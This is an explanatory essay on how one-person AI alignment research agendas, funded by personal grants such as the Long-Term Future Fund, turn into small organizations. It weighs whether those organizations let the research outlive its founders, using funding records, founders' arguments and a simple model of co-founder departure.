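# Turning one-person alignment research agendas into small organizations

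## How one researcher's work becomes an organization

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers in the field tend to organize their work into agendas, each a connected line of research with its own central question, methods and planned steps. John Wentworth's agenda, for example, centers on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the concepts people use, such as "tree" or "person", are natural enough that almost any AI model would learn similar ones through training. His next step in 2021 was to develop tools for testing it. If the hypothesis is true, there is some chance that a model would turn out aligned without much further effort.

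Many agendas began with one independent researcher, someone who does alignment research without an employer. Independent researchers usually live on personal grants, which go to a named individual rather than an organization and typically last months. When the individual moved on, the research often stopped. Since about 2021, incubators, fiscal sponsors and shared offices, mainly in Berkeley and London, have helped independent researchers found small nonprofits and startups, partly in the hope that the research will continue after the person who started it leaves.

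### Living on personal grants

The best public record of this way of life comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017, when few other funders made grants for AI safety. It belonged to EA Funds, a grantmaking group within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. By the time the fund closed in 2026, it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, an average of about $42,000 each. Not all of the grants concerned AI. About 45 percent of the fund's money in 2022 came from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

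An applicant sent the fund a proposal and a budget. Most of the fund's managers had other jobs in the field. One of them reviewed the application and often asked other researchers about the applicant. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the managers then set the sum. They estimated what the person would earn for similar work in industry and took roughly 70 percent of that as a guide, especially for people without a track record. The grant did not include health insurance, an office or administrative help. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, thought self-employed people need 20 to 40 percent more than employees to make up for such costs.

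The sums and lengths varied a great deal, as a few stipends from the same list show. The monthly figures are simple division.

| Researcher | Length | Grant | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhengbo Xiang | 18 months | $30,000 | $1,700 |
| Arun Jose | 4 months | $15,478 | $3,900 |
| Tamsin Leake | 6 months | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Garrett Baker | 12 months | $96,000 | $8,000 |
| Joseph Bloom | 6 months | $50,000 | $8,300 |
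| Nicholas Kees Dupuis | 12 months | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| Alexander Turner | 12 months | $220,000 | $18,300 |

Vanessa Kosoy works on the learning-theoretic agenda, which approaches alignment through the mathematics of how agents learn. In April 2023, the fund gave her one of the longer grants, $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, paid the other half, so her full stipend was about $100,000 a year. She had received a similar sum from the fund in late 2020.

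To renew a grant, a researcher applies again, and the manager decides whether to pay for more work based on what the last grant produced. Turner received $30,000 in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, then $31,500 in 2022 to top up a research fellowship. In March 2023 the fund gave $115,411 to a team of five that he led, and a month later it approved the $220,000 in the table. Over those four years his subject moved from limiting an AI system's side effects to when AI systems would seek power, and then to "shard theory", an account of how training forms a system's values. Habryka, who wrote up these grants, disagreed "pretty strongly" with most of the directions Turner chose, but recommended the money because he thought the work was good and had found more insight in it than he expected.

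A researcher with a good record can still be turned down when the fund is short of money. At the end of 2022 the managers raised their standard enough that, by their own ratings, they would have rejected 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier that year. In July 2023 the fund held just under $1 million, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that still met the new standard. Its acceptance rate was 37.4 percent between January 2022 and April 2023. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported a rate of 19.3 percent for the next eleven months.

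Individuals can still apply for this kind of money, but from different funders. The successor that EA Funds set up in 2026 makes grants to individuals and new organizations, typically of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Some of the old fund's managers are giving out most of its remaining balance through Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors choose grants together. The platform's first round was to give out $15 million to $25 million, and individuals were eligible.

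### Why the agenda depends on the person

One reason is the grant itself, which ends when its holder stops. Anyone who wanted to take over the research would have to apply in their own name and on their own record, which matters because the fund's managers often backed a person more than a topic. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), Evan Hubinger explained a $35,000 grant to Wentworth. Hubinger liked the natural abstraction work, but he would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't, because he thought researchers who have proved themselves should have "a sort of tenure". Later that year, the fund recommended Wentworth to a private donor for another $50,000, according to EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021).

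Much of the reasoning behind an agenda also stays unwritten. Researchers publish results more readily than their reasons for choosing a problem, the approaches they tried and dropped, or how far they trust their conclusions. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, gave this as a reason for funding AXRP, a podcast of interviews with alignment researchers, because informal conversation can bring out motives and levels of confidence better than papers can. In Kosoy's more extreme case, Habryka had engaged little with her agenda, found it technically dense, and had not found anyone else who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. He relied on positive references and on the understanding she had shown in comments on other subjects. Others may have understood the agenda, since this was one busy evaluator's experience and Kosoy had published a good deal of her work in blog posts. But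 a funder in Habryka's position who wanted the agenda to continue without her would have struggled even to judge a candidate to take it over.

An independent researcher also has to arrange the criticism that an employee gets from colleagues. When Adam Shimi applied for $60,000 to spend a year on alignment, Adam Gleave, another of the fund's managers, worried that it is hard to be productive in isolation. He was reassured in part because Hubinger, then at MIRI, was informally mentoring Shimi for about an hour a week. Daniel Eth had a related worry about Tegan McCaslin, who studied AI forecasting and was about to receive her third grant. He thought her research had received less attention than it deserved, and he noted that independent work is less likely to have an organization or network that passes it on. Relationships like Shimi's with Hubinger are personal and can't be transferred to a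 successor.

### The steps from grant to organization

The first step toward an organization is usually a result that strangers can assess, though researchers take the steps in different orders and sometimes skip one. Jessica Rumbelow got her result at MATS, a training program that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors. She and Matthew Watkins discovered odd text strings that made language models behave erratically. In March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave her $195,000 to start Leap Laboratories, an organization for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Matthew Gray, who evaluated the application, said the strength of the earlier research was his main reason for supporting it.

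The next step is often to find a collaborator. Two or more people can share a grant without founding an organization. In the same month, the fund gave four MATS participants a joint grant of $167,480 for six months of work on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. Such arrangements don't settle who decides on the direction or what happens to the project if someone leaves. A researcher who has an idea but no partner may go to an incubator, a program that selects would-be founders and gives them training, help finding a co-founder, advisers and access to first funders. One such program, in London, has worked with alignment researchers in particular.

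Once several people depend on the same money, somebody has to hold it, run a payroll and sign contracts. Founders can incorporate their own company or charity, applying for tax-exempt status if it is a charity. Or they can use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers money for a project without its own charity. The sponsor usually employs the project's staff and charges a share of the project's income. The choice also matters to funders. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, an outgoing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund listed grants to individuals among the kinds that had been legally complex for the charity that housed the fund.

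A small group also needs somewhere to work. Shared offices rent or lend desks to researchers and small groups from several organizations, and funders often subsidize them. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) opened one in September 2023. Leap, independent researchers and several training programs moved in, so someone on a personal grant could sit near people who had already founded an organization.

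Seed money determines a new organization's initial runway, which is how long it can pay its costs from the money it holds. Leap's $195,000 was for one year. Jeffrey Ladish's $98,000 for starting the risk-assessment group Palisade Research covered his stipend and operating expenses for six months. By comparison, Kosoy's personal grant ran for two years. So a new organization doesn't necessarily make the research more financially secure than a good personal grant would, and the same money may have to support more people.

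The founder has to find time between fundraising and administration to teach the first hires the agenda, including the parts that nobody has written down. How much of the founder's reasoning they learn depends heavily on their daily work. An engineer who only runs the founder's experiments learns less of it than a researcher who argues with the founder about which experiments to run.

A charity also needs a board, which can appoint and dismiss its director. (A sponsored project comes under the sponsor's board.) This gives people other than the founder the formal power to decide what happens when the founder leaves. But early boards often consist of people the founder invited, and a board may not be able to find a new director who understands the research.

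### Entity, staff and agenda continuity

An organization can survive its founder's departure in more than one sense:

- **Entity continuity:** the legal organization or sponsored project still exists.
- **Staff continuity:** people are still paid to work in it.
- **Agenda continuity:** the research goes on, inside or outside the organization, after its originator has stopped doing it.

In a hypothetical case, Mara Lind spends two years on personal grants, studying how to tell whether an AI model's stated reasons for an answer are its real ones. She founds the Lind Institute, hires four people and recruits a board. Three years later she leaves for a job at an AI company. The board promotes one of the engineers to director, and he finds steady income testing customer-service chatbots for banks. The institute has entity continuity and staff continuity because it keeps its name, bank account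 and four staff. It lacks agenda continuity because nobody there works on Lind's question any longer, and nobody elsewhere has taken it up.

The Lind Institute was a founder-bound organization, meaning that its research would stop or change beyond recognition if its founder left. This was true even in its best years, when an outsider would have seen a healthy group with a board and a payroll. Deciding whether research has changed beyond recognition takes some judgment, since agendas also change while their founders are still leading them, as Turner's did. A fair test is whether the people who remain are still trying to answer the original question, even by other methods.

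A research agenda can also outlive its organization, as Lind's would have if the institute had closed and a university group had picked up the question. Something close to this happened to the Long-Term Future Fund itself, although it gave grants and did no research. When its managers stepped back in 2026, EA Funds could have kept the name and put new people in charge. The outgoing manager argued against this in *Closing the LTFF*, because the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgment and a new team had not yet earned its reputation. The old fund closed, and small, early grants continued under another name with different staff.

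Founding an organization gives a research agenda only some kinds of continuity. Registration or a sponsorship agreement provides an entity within months, and salaries keep staff in place for as long as the funding lasts. Neither transfers the founder's reasoning, contacts or standing with funders to anyone else. While the founder still runs the research, the organization's success does not show whether the agenda would survive their departure, because nobody has yet had to carry on without them.

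## The case for building organizations around individual agendas

Catalyze Impact and LISA both set out to help alignment researchers build organizations in London. Alexandra Bos started Catalyze, an incubator, in 2023. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, co-founded LISA. Marius Hobbhahn, who advised LISA, had recently founded Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. He made the fullest argument for new organizations in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (Hobbhahn, 2023). All three founders had a stake in the conclusion. Hobbhahn called his own piece "certainly biased", and Kidd declared a conflict of interest when he restated the case in *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025).

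### Why personal grants seemed inadequate

The argument begins with a shortage of jobs, as training programs were turning out more capable people than research groups would hire. Many graduates therefore lived on personal grants or left the field. When Catalyze Impact advertised for a co-founder in 2023, Bos estimated that only 100 to 300 people worldwide were doing AI safety research and blamed a near-total lack of jobs. A reader asked for figures on MATS graduates and learned that MATS was still compiling them.

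Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as positions. The low figure counts people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high one includes people who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. He had no solid method for this and based the guess on the applications Apollo received and on seeing other groups reject people he thought somebody should hire.

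Kidd had better numbers. MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. Kidd also reported that applications from would-be mentors were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, and applications from trainees faster still, while deployed research talent grew by a factor of only 1.25. At that rate it would grow about sixfold in eight years, but he wanted the field to grow ten- to a hundredfold. These figures mostly show competition for places in a training program, but not how many of the rejected applicants could do good research, or how many graduates looked for a job and didn't find one.

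Existing groups could have created the missing jobs, but in a late 2023 funding proposal, Catalyze Impact expected them to keep growing too slowly. It had gathered that growth is hard and doesn't suit every group. To estimate how much growth the problem required, Hobbhahn compared alignment with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, and the Apollo program, which employed 400,000. He thought 100 to 500 people were working on alignment, so matching those projects would take roughly a thousandfold increase. If transformative AI arrived around 2040, the field would have to grow tenfold every five years. He expected it by 2033 or earlier and preferred tenfold growth every two years, which he thought would probably take new organizations. He called all this speculative, and the estimate depends almost entirely on which projects alignment is compared with.

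One critic who replied to Kidd in 2025 thought that large employers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind could hire plenty of people, but expected much of that hiring to do harm. If so, the shortage by then was in jobs outside the AI companies.

The founders also thought that people do less research alone. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who announced LISA in February 2024, state this flatly and add that lone researchers lack a network to motivate them and challenge their ideas. Hobbhahn found teamwork more productive and more fun. Nobody measured the difference, and a fair comparison would be hard, since some people work alone because no group would hire them. One engineer who replied to Hobbhahn was sick of having no colleagues after a year and a half of working on alignment alone, helped by a small grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The engineer, who had earlier led a team in industry,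 wanted to found an organization, but Hobbhahn's post led to "a good position" instead, which presumably ended the isolation.

Short grants may also keep older researchers out. Catalyze Impact considered independent research a poor option for anyone with a mortgage and a family, and Hobbhahn thought that almost nobody with a family or work experience would take the risk. He also noticed that women were more reluctant than men, but called this anecdotal. These are also impressions, but they are plausible when grants last only a few months. They are a better argument for creating salaried jobs than for becoming a founder, because a founder faces the same uncertainty until the first large grant arrives. Catalyze planned to pay participants $2,400 a month during its program, which it admitted was quite low.

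Fox and colleagues argued that promising researchers lose time to paperwork, such as setting up a legal entity that can receive grants, but they didn't say how much time. Operations were less of a problem for Hobbhahn, who had worried before starting Apollo that they would hold it back but found many good operations people and a lot of outside help. In any case, a researcher who founds an organization takes on more paperwork than one who doesn't, so the paperwork argument mainly supports fiscal sponsorship.

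Bos's first plan for Catalyze Impact followed that logic. In spring 2023 she meant to help independent researchers raise grants and find mentors, and to employ them through a fiscal sponsor, without asking them to found organizations. By the autumn she had switched to incubating organizations. The new proposal was still based on the shortage of jobs, but it emphasized that senior people would not live on grants and that organizations could do larger, better-coordinated research.

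The remaining premise is that alignment has no agreed framework. Fox and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to pursue many agendas at once, and thought that the most useful ones might not exist yet. They planned to spread LISA's support widely and expected some of the ideas to fail. Given the uncertainty, their argument is reasonable. LISA also had some evidence that agendas could develop in its office. Its residents had worked on several as part of MATS, including developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training.

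But Bos had used the same premise to defend independent research, since people without an employer choose their own direction. New organizations also don't necessarily add variety. Hobbhahn thought a new group could spend its first year or so replicating or extending other people's work. A commenter on Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program* (2023) objected that this left out time to understand the problem and form new approaches. The commenter argued that funders and others expected a mapped-out agenda within a few months, which favored ideas that were already popular, and that a group would realistically need two years of guaranteed funding to spend six months exploring.

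### From an organization to a lasting agenda

LISA offered researchers and small groups "financial stability, collective recognition, and accountability", and Catalyze wanted strong founding teams with enough money for collaborative research. Neither explicitly promised that an agenda would survive its originator, but their plans contain most of what that would require.

The organization starts with a co-founder, who can carry on if the other founder leaves. The board may also find a new director among the staff. Hobbhahn said he knew lots of people who had no experience of research leadership but could competently run an agenda for three to ten people. By then funders and recruits trust the organization's name, so the new director doesn't have to build a reputation from nothing. The name also helps attract larger and longer grants than an individual could get. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety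 Seed Funding Network* offers new nonprofit teams about $50,000 to $300,000, and Catalyze hoped that at least 30 percent of its organizations would each raise more than $1 million within a year.

The co-founder may be the wrong person to inherit the research, though. Catalyze Impact wanted to pair researchers with people who had complementary skills, such as finance, law and hiring. Its *AI Safety Incubation Program* asked these generalists for an introductory-course understanding of AI safety. Such a partner could manage payroll and raise money, but would probably struggle to judge which experiment to run next.

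Catalyze Impact offered to help founders write a charter and vet board members so that their organizations would not drift into making AI systems more capable. Its list of risks includes poor fit between co-founders and running short of money a few years after founding, but not a founder leaving.

Larger grants were not guaranteed either. Ajeya Cotra, who ran technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, replied to Hobbhahn in 2023 that the funder set a "different and higher bar" for funding someone to start an organization than for funding that person's career development or doctorate. She wrote that seed grants often led to complications, particularly with younger and less experienced founders. She was also the only person there who worked primarily on technical research grants, and she had little time for complex proposals. As a result, a researcher who founded an organization that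 year might have found it harder to raise money.

The least supported step in the argument is the inference that an agenda will survive its originator once an organization exists. Catalyze Impact planned to check whether participants still worked with their co-founders four months after the program, how much money the organizations raised in a year, and whether they published good research within two years, for example four papers at leading conferences. An organization that depends on its founder could pass all of these tests. Fox and colleagues planned regular reviews of their residents' impact and quarterly progress reports from LISA's research fellows, but these also wouldn't show whether an agenda could survive its originator.

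Hobbhahn's argument doesn't depend on this step. He thought that even if more than half of new organizations failed, little would be lost, because many of their staff would otherwise have been unable to contribute. They would have learned useful skills and could move to another group. On this view, an organization is worth founding if it lets five people do three years of alignment research they would not otherwise have done, even if the agenda then ends. This is the strongest form of the case, since it depends only on the jobs being real and the research being useful. It supports funding new organizations, but it gives no reason to expect their research to continue after their founders leave.

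### When AI companies hire the best people

Fox and colleagues themselves raised the objection that if a small number of researchers do most of the valuable work, AI companies may hire them and leave places like LISA to house the rest. They answered that they saw helping residents into industry safety jobs as part of LISA's mission, and that industry doesn't support many of the agendas, so someone needs to support the neglected ones elsewhere. They listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute among the employers that had already hired LISA residents. Hobbhahn answered the same objection by saying that nobody can reliably predict who the most valuable researchers will be, and that even those people get more done with a team around them.

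These are good answers if LISA's purpose is to develop researchers, but they count a resident who takes a company job as a success whatever happens to the agenda. The two answers also conflict when an agenda is neglected. If no company supports a line of research, a company that hires its originator will probably assign them to something else, and the research stops unless a colleague stays to continue it. Hobbhahn accepted that small groups are vulnerable to this. He thought the leading AI companies could probably hire anyone they wanted, given their money, status and computing power, and that the choice should be the researcher's.

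### Why Geoffrey Irving started a nonprofit in 2026

Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind before joining what is now the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where he became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026), he announced that he was leaving for family reasons, moving back to the Bay Area and starting a nonprofit for alignment research.

Irving moved for family reasons, but those don't explain why he chose to found an organization when he could have rejoined a company. When he left DeepMind in 2023, he believed that most of the safety research he would have wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, with its scale and its access to the newest models. He now calls this "a bad take". Companies have an advantage in some research, such as work that requires full-scale training runs. But Irving thinks that this advantage, together with company culture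 and some groupthink, has confined their safety efforts to a fairly narrow set of strategies. This is an impression from someone about to compete with those companies for staff, but he had seen several of them from the inside.

He launched the nonprofit as Sequent and has since renamed it Resolution. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported in June that it brought together researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) had described Timaeus as a small, remote-first group working on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn. Timaeus was close to the kind of organization that proponents of new organizations wanted. Hobbhahn had named co-founder Jesse Hoogland's work on the theory as worth at least $500,000 for a year, and Stan van Wingerden, another co-founder, sat on Catalyze's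 board.

Yet both men, now among the founders of Resolution, concluded that small organizations were not enough. They and their colleagues argue that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. They want AI systems to do much of the research, which takes more engineering and computing power than a small group can easily afford. AI companies may also withhold access to their best models from groups without strong security. And if superintelligence is a few years away, groups that exchange ideas every six months will get only a few chances to build on each other's work. Resolution therefore aims for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

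Its founders still preferred to stay outside the AI companies. They expect it to be easier to raise the alarm from outside if alignment turns out to be very hard, and they want to avoid being drawn into the companies' more urgent short-term work.

*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Resolution went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks. Of the total, $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing power the organization needs. The full $160 million is more than four times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its lifetime. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start.

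Resolution's founders share the earlier belief in collaboration and in pursuing many agendas at once, but they describe a different staffing problem. In 2023 the worry was that good people could not find jobs. Resolution now says a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending the available money, and admits that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse. It does not currently plan to hire early-career researchers who would need substantial mentoring, so it will have to find successors among established researchers.

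Irving and his colleagues have tried to keep some advantages of small groups. A handful of research directors will report to Irving, and each will run an area with substantial freedom over its direction and hiring. If a director leaves, the organization and its money will remain, and colleagues in related areas may know enough to judge a successor. But Resolution expects its final set of areas to depend on which directors join, and an area that begins because one person joined may well end when that person leaves.

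## The case that such organizations stay bound to their founders

Most organizations that grew out of one person's research are far smaller than Resolution and have a single agenda that only one person can lead. Critics think these organizations usually stay bound to their founders, so that a payroll, a board and a legal entity provide little more continuity than a personal grant does. Much of the support for this view comes from founders, grantmakers and researchers who were writing about something else.

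### How an organization depends on its founder

Donors who seem to trust an organization may instead trust the person who runs it. The clearest public example is the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed rather than hand its name to a new team. EA Funds had already promised, when it announced its merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism, to consider renaming any fund whose staff changed significantly. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had evaluated the fund in 2023 and relied on it for recommendations. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the 2023 conclusion doesn't apply to the fund's successor, partly because the managers are new.

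The successor did inherit some goodwill. It started with about $1 million, kept the old fund's head as an adviser, and appears on Giving What We Can's list of supported programs. A research organization that loses its founder might also keep some goodwill, but the new director would have to win the large grants again quickly, since even an established group such as the Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) aims to hold only 12 months of reserves.

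The founder's research judgment is harder to hand over than the money. Abram Demski, who works on AI safety and decision theory, tried to pass his on. In spring 2025 he ran a project with four mentees and recorded most of the meetings, hoping to publish videos that explained his agenda. But he disliked hearing himself talk and found it hard to edit the recordings or even review other people's edits. When he wrote *Understanding Trust project update* in January 2026, two videos were online and more were on the way. Two of the mentees had become co-authors of his paper, and the weekly meetings had continued. Demski evidently passed on some of the agenda, but mostly to the people who worked with him.

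A successor also has to make choices that no recording covers. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* wrote that founders must constantly judge what is best, have no mentors to defer to, and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. The commenter thought this was true even within an existing agenda, and said most attempts to found interpretability organizations seemed doomed. Another warned that people easily slip from the right problem to an easier and useless one. If this happened under a successor, the organization could keep publishing papers after the agenda had ended. The first commenter could hardly think of a successful organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder, but someone else asked whether Apollo Research had started with one. Some founders presumably learn this judgment on the job, and a successor could too.

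New organizations are often too small to include anyone who could succeed the founder. The fund that replaced the Long-Term Future Fund rarely gives more than $300,000, according to EA Funds, and a typical first grant pays for only one or two people at the stipends the earlier fund paid. The founder's motives may also keep the team dependent. A commenter on Kidd's post described "reluctant founders", researchers who create a team because they see more work than they can do themselves. Such founders are likely to hire assistants rather than possible successors.

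In principle, the board deals with succession. Karnofsky's *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, which draws on his experience as a member of many boards and as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes a board that usually has three to ten members, most with other jobs, and meets every few months. The staff, especially the chief executive, set much of the agenda. The board has complete formal power, even to dissolve the organization, but depends on the founder for most of what it knows.

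Board members who do form their own view may not stay long. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, wrote about boards in general and found disagreement rare. He thought that a member who firmly disagrees with the founder or chief executive about the organization's vision almost always leaves quietly. A commenter on *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* doubted that replacing the founder was a real option in many cases. If an organization began as one person's mission, the board could keep that person in charge or be left with a "zombie org that probably dies shortly". The commenter thought the board then had a duty to close the organization if its donors would want this, and to redistribute the remaining money. But the chief executive, not the donors, chooses the board members. The commenter also noted that large funders have enormous power over small organizations and often investigate them thoroughly. This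 is a real check on a founder, but withdrawing funding does not provide anyone else to continue the research.

A founder may be unable to find a successor. Another of Kidd's commenters argued that the reason to found an organization is that everyone else is neglecting a problem, and saw little point in starting "the 5th evals company". If so, the projects most worth founding will have the fewest people ready to take them over. The same problem arises for Kidd's supporters, who value founders because an organization might not exist without them. When QURI, a small nonprofit that built estimation software, stopped developing new tools in 2026, its founder saw little for a successor to take over.

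Disagreement within alignment further shrinks the pool of possible successors. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of AI modeled on the human brain, wrote in *My AGI safety research* that practically everyone in the field, himself included, thinks many of the others are pursuing projects that would make things worse if they succeeded. People who believe this about an agenda won't take it over, even for a salary.

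### What a second founder adds

Adding a co-founder makes an agenda more likely to survive only if either founder can continue it alone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each person has a 25 percent chance of leaving in any year, independently of everyone else. The probability that one researcher is still working on the agenda after three years is 0.75³, or 0.42. If the agenda has two founders and needs both, its probability of surviving that long is 0.42², or 0.18. If either can continue alone, the research stops only once both have left, and the probability of survival rises to 0.67.

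Adding a second founder can make an agenda less secure, depending on whether one founder could continue the research if the other left. Let *s* be the probability that a given founder stays for the whole period, and *q* the probability that a founder left alone can continue the research. The agenda survives with probability *s*² + 2*s*(1 − *s*)*q*. This is greater than *s*, the probability for a lone researcher, only if *q* is more than one half, however often founders leave.

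Incubators tend to look for complementary founders, as Catalyze Impact did when it sought generalists to join researchers. If the researcher could easily replace such a partner, the agenda would depend on the researcher alone, and its probability of survival would be 0.42, as before. If the organization could not raise money or pay its staff without the partner, the probability would fall toward 0.18. Complementary founders may well get more done while both are there, but neither can take over the other's work if one leaves. With two researchers who each understand the agenda, the probability of survival would be much closer to 0.67.

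The assumption that founders leave independently is doubtful. Both founders lose their salaries when a grant ends, both may decide that the research isn't working, and one AI company may hire them both. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that such an event makes both founders leave, and that each founder's total risk of leaving is still 25 percent a year.

| Arrangement | Probability of survival after three years, independent departures | With a 10 percent yearly chance that both leave |
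|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Two founders, both essential | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Two founders, either can carry on | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Shared risks make the founders' departures coincide more often, which reduces both the benefit of a capable co-founder and the harm of needing both founders. If the founders always left together, every figure in the table would be 0.42.

One departure may also cause another. The remaining founder has to do both founders' jobs, and must also reassure the funders and perhaps buy out or compensate the departing partner. If the remaining founder's chance of leaving doubles to 50 percent a year from the following year, and there are no shared events, the 0.67 falls to 0.50, which is only slightly better than the figure for one researcher on a grant.

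### What critics would do instead

An alternative to building an organization is to fund the originator for longer and add a light affiliation, such as a desk, some colleagues and an institution's name. After Coordinal Research, a startup that tried to automate safety research, wound down, its founder wondered whether this would have been better. Demski works in roughly this way. Grants and donations paid for his research in 2025 and 2026, and at the start of 2026 he was inviting donations for 2027. This gave him more warning of a funding gap than someone on a six-month grant would have.

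Byrnes has had longer support without founding an organization. In *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, he explains that he began studying the subject in his free time in 2019. A grant from Beth Barnes and a donor lottery run by the Centre for Effective Altruism supported him from March 2021 to August 2022. Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, have paid for his research since then. In August 2026, four years into that arrangement, Byrnes was still publishing regularly and describing himself as a research fellow at Astera.

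Astera offers its fellows generous terms, typically supporting them "for several years so that they may pursue their projects with maximum autonomy". Byrnes lives in Boston, across the country from his employer. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he described his job as "mostly independent reading and research". The main published condition is that everything Astera funds must be open, and none of its time or money may go into journal articles. The foundation's list of fellows gives no salary or end date.

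Byrnes has used the freedom to stay with one question. He expects someone eventually to build AI that learns much as the human brain does, and he wants its developers to know which motivations to give it. His method, though, has changed a good deal. After working for years mostly on the neuroscience of human social instincts, he turned in 2025 to the alignment problem itself. That change might have been harder if he had hired neuroscientists.

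The agenda still depends heavily on Byrnes, although he has done more than most to make it usable by others. He wrote a 15-post introduction to it, then turned the series into a 200-page preprint because some readers couldn't or wouldn't cite blog posts. He also published a list of neuroscience questions he had set aside, in case readers wanted to work on them. His coworker Seth Herd knows the work well enough to have caught a critical mistake in one draft. On the podcast, though, Byrnes said he would much rather attract people from outside AI safety than draw researchers away from other safety work. This is considerate toward a small field, but it makes an experienced successor less likely.

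Critics can fairly argue that the fellowship gives an agenda about as much continuity as a two-person nonprofit would, with far less administration. But such fellowships are rare. Astera lists three current fellows, and Byrnes is the only one whose work it describes as AI safety. Astera's *Research Scientist*, a job advertisement, puts the foundation's endowment at more than $3 billion, which few possible hosts could match. So these fellowships can protect some established agendas, but they would do little about the shortage of jobs that led people to found organizations.

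Long personal grants from ordinary charities also have drawbacks. *Closing the LTFF*, an outgoing manager's account, reports that many unusual grants, including some to individuals, took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The manager gradually began to judge applications partly by what the charity could handle. The charity and EA Funds are working on easier procedures, but a grant to an organization can spare a funder some of this trouble.

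A researcher can also take a post inside an institution that already has several agendas, such as FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit founded in 2022. *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) lists work there on the robustness of AI systems, learning human values from less data, and model evaluation. If the leader of one of these lines of research left, the institute would still have a payroll and colleagues who could understand the papers. But it could also move the money to a different line, which would help the institute but end the agenda.

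Posts like these can spread an agenda across organizations. Gradient Institute employs Liam Carroll, who uses singular learning theory to build tools for AI safety assurance, and Timaeus jointly funds his position. If Timaeus lost its founders, at least one person elsewhere would still be using the theory and could teach it to others. A university post can have a similar effect. Randy O'Reilly, another Astera fellow, is a professor at the University of California, Davis, although his subject is computational neuroscience. A researcher who joins an AI company has less control over which questions to pursue.

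Founders can start an organization and join a host later. Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded Simplex to study how AI systems represent the world. *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) described it as an Astera grantee. Astera's *Adam Shai* now lists Shai as Simplex's co-lead within Obelisk, one of the foundation's programs, and the job advertisement says that the Simplex team leads Astera's safety work. The founders seem to have kept their team and subject while joining a much richer institution, but they now depend more on its plans.

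### When an agenda should end

All these arrangements make sense only if the research is worth continuing. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives one reason to doubt that it is. If alignment is very hard and developers don't realize it, safety research could fix the visible failures of weaker AI systems without solving the problem that makes stronger ones dangerous. The weaker systems would become profitable, and developers might release the next generation sooner because it looked safe. The post doesn't claim that this outcome is likely, and it describes other conditions under which the same research would be very valuable.

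Its author thought researchers should continue while they were unsure, because stopping a research program is much easier than starting one. A commenter replied that the opposite is often true, because work that people earn a living from can be very hard to stop, especially if outsiders struggle to evaluate it. The author called this "very reasonable". The commenter's point applies well to a small alignment organization. A founder who no longer believes in the agenda has to end other people's jobs as well as their own, and may be the only person able to explain why, so finding the staff other work is a tempting alternative.

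A researcher without employees can abandon a line of research more easily. In 2025 Byrnes spent time studying what might happen if several powerful AI systems existed at once. He collected many notes but remained confused, came to think the question was probably moot, and dropped it. His plan for 2026 could lead him to end much more of his work. He wants to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AI or prove that it has no solution, and such a proof would count as success but leave little reason to continue.

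An originator's loss of faith alone shouldn't decide whether an agenda ends, though. People give up on research because they are exhausted, their last experiment failed, or someone has offered them a better job. A colleague who knows the work may have good reason to disagree. Personal grants make it too easy for an agenda to end, since any of these reasons will stop the work. The critics have a stronger case when the originator gives a reason about the research itself that nobody who understands the agenda disputes.

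### Whether organizations outgrow their founders

Supporters of new organizations can reply that two years is too soon to judge. An organization of that age may have had one large grant and two employees. After six years, it may have several funders, a board that has watched the staff at work, and researchers who have spent years debating priorities with the founder. On this view, it is normal for an organization to be bound to its founder early on. EA Funds makes part of this argument when it says that organizations take time to build and that someone has to write small checks before larger funders can write theirs.

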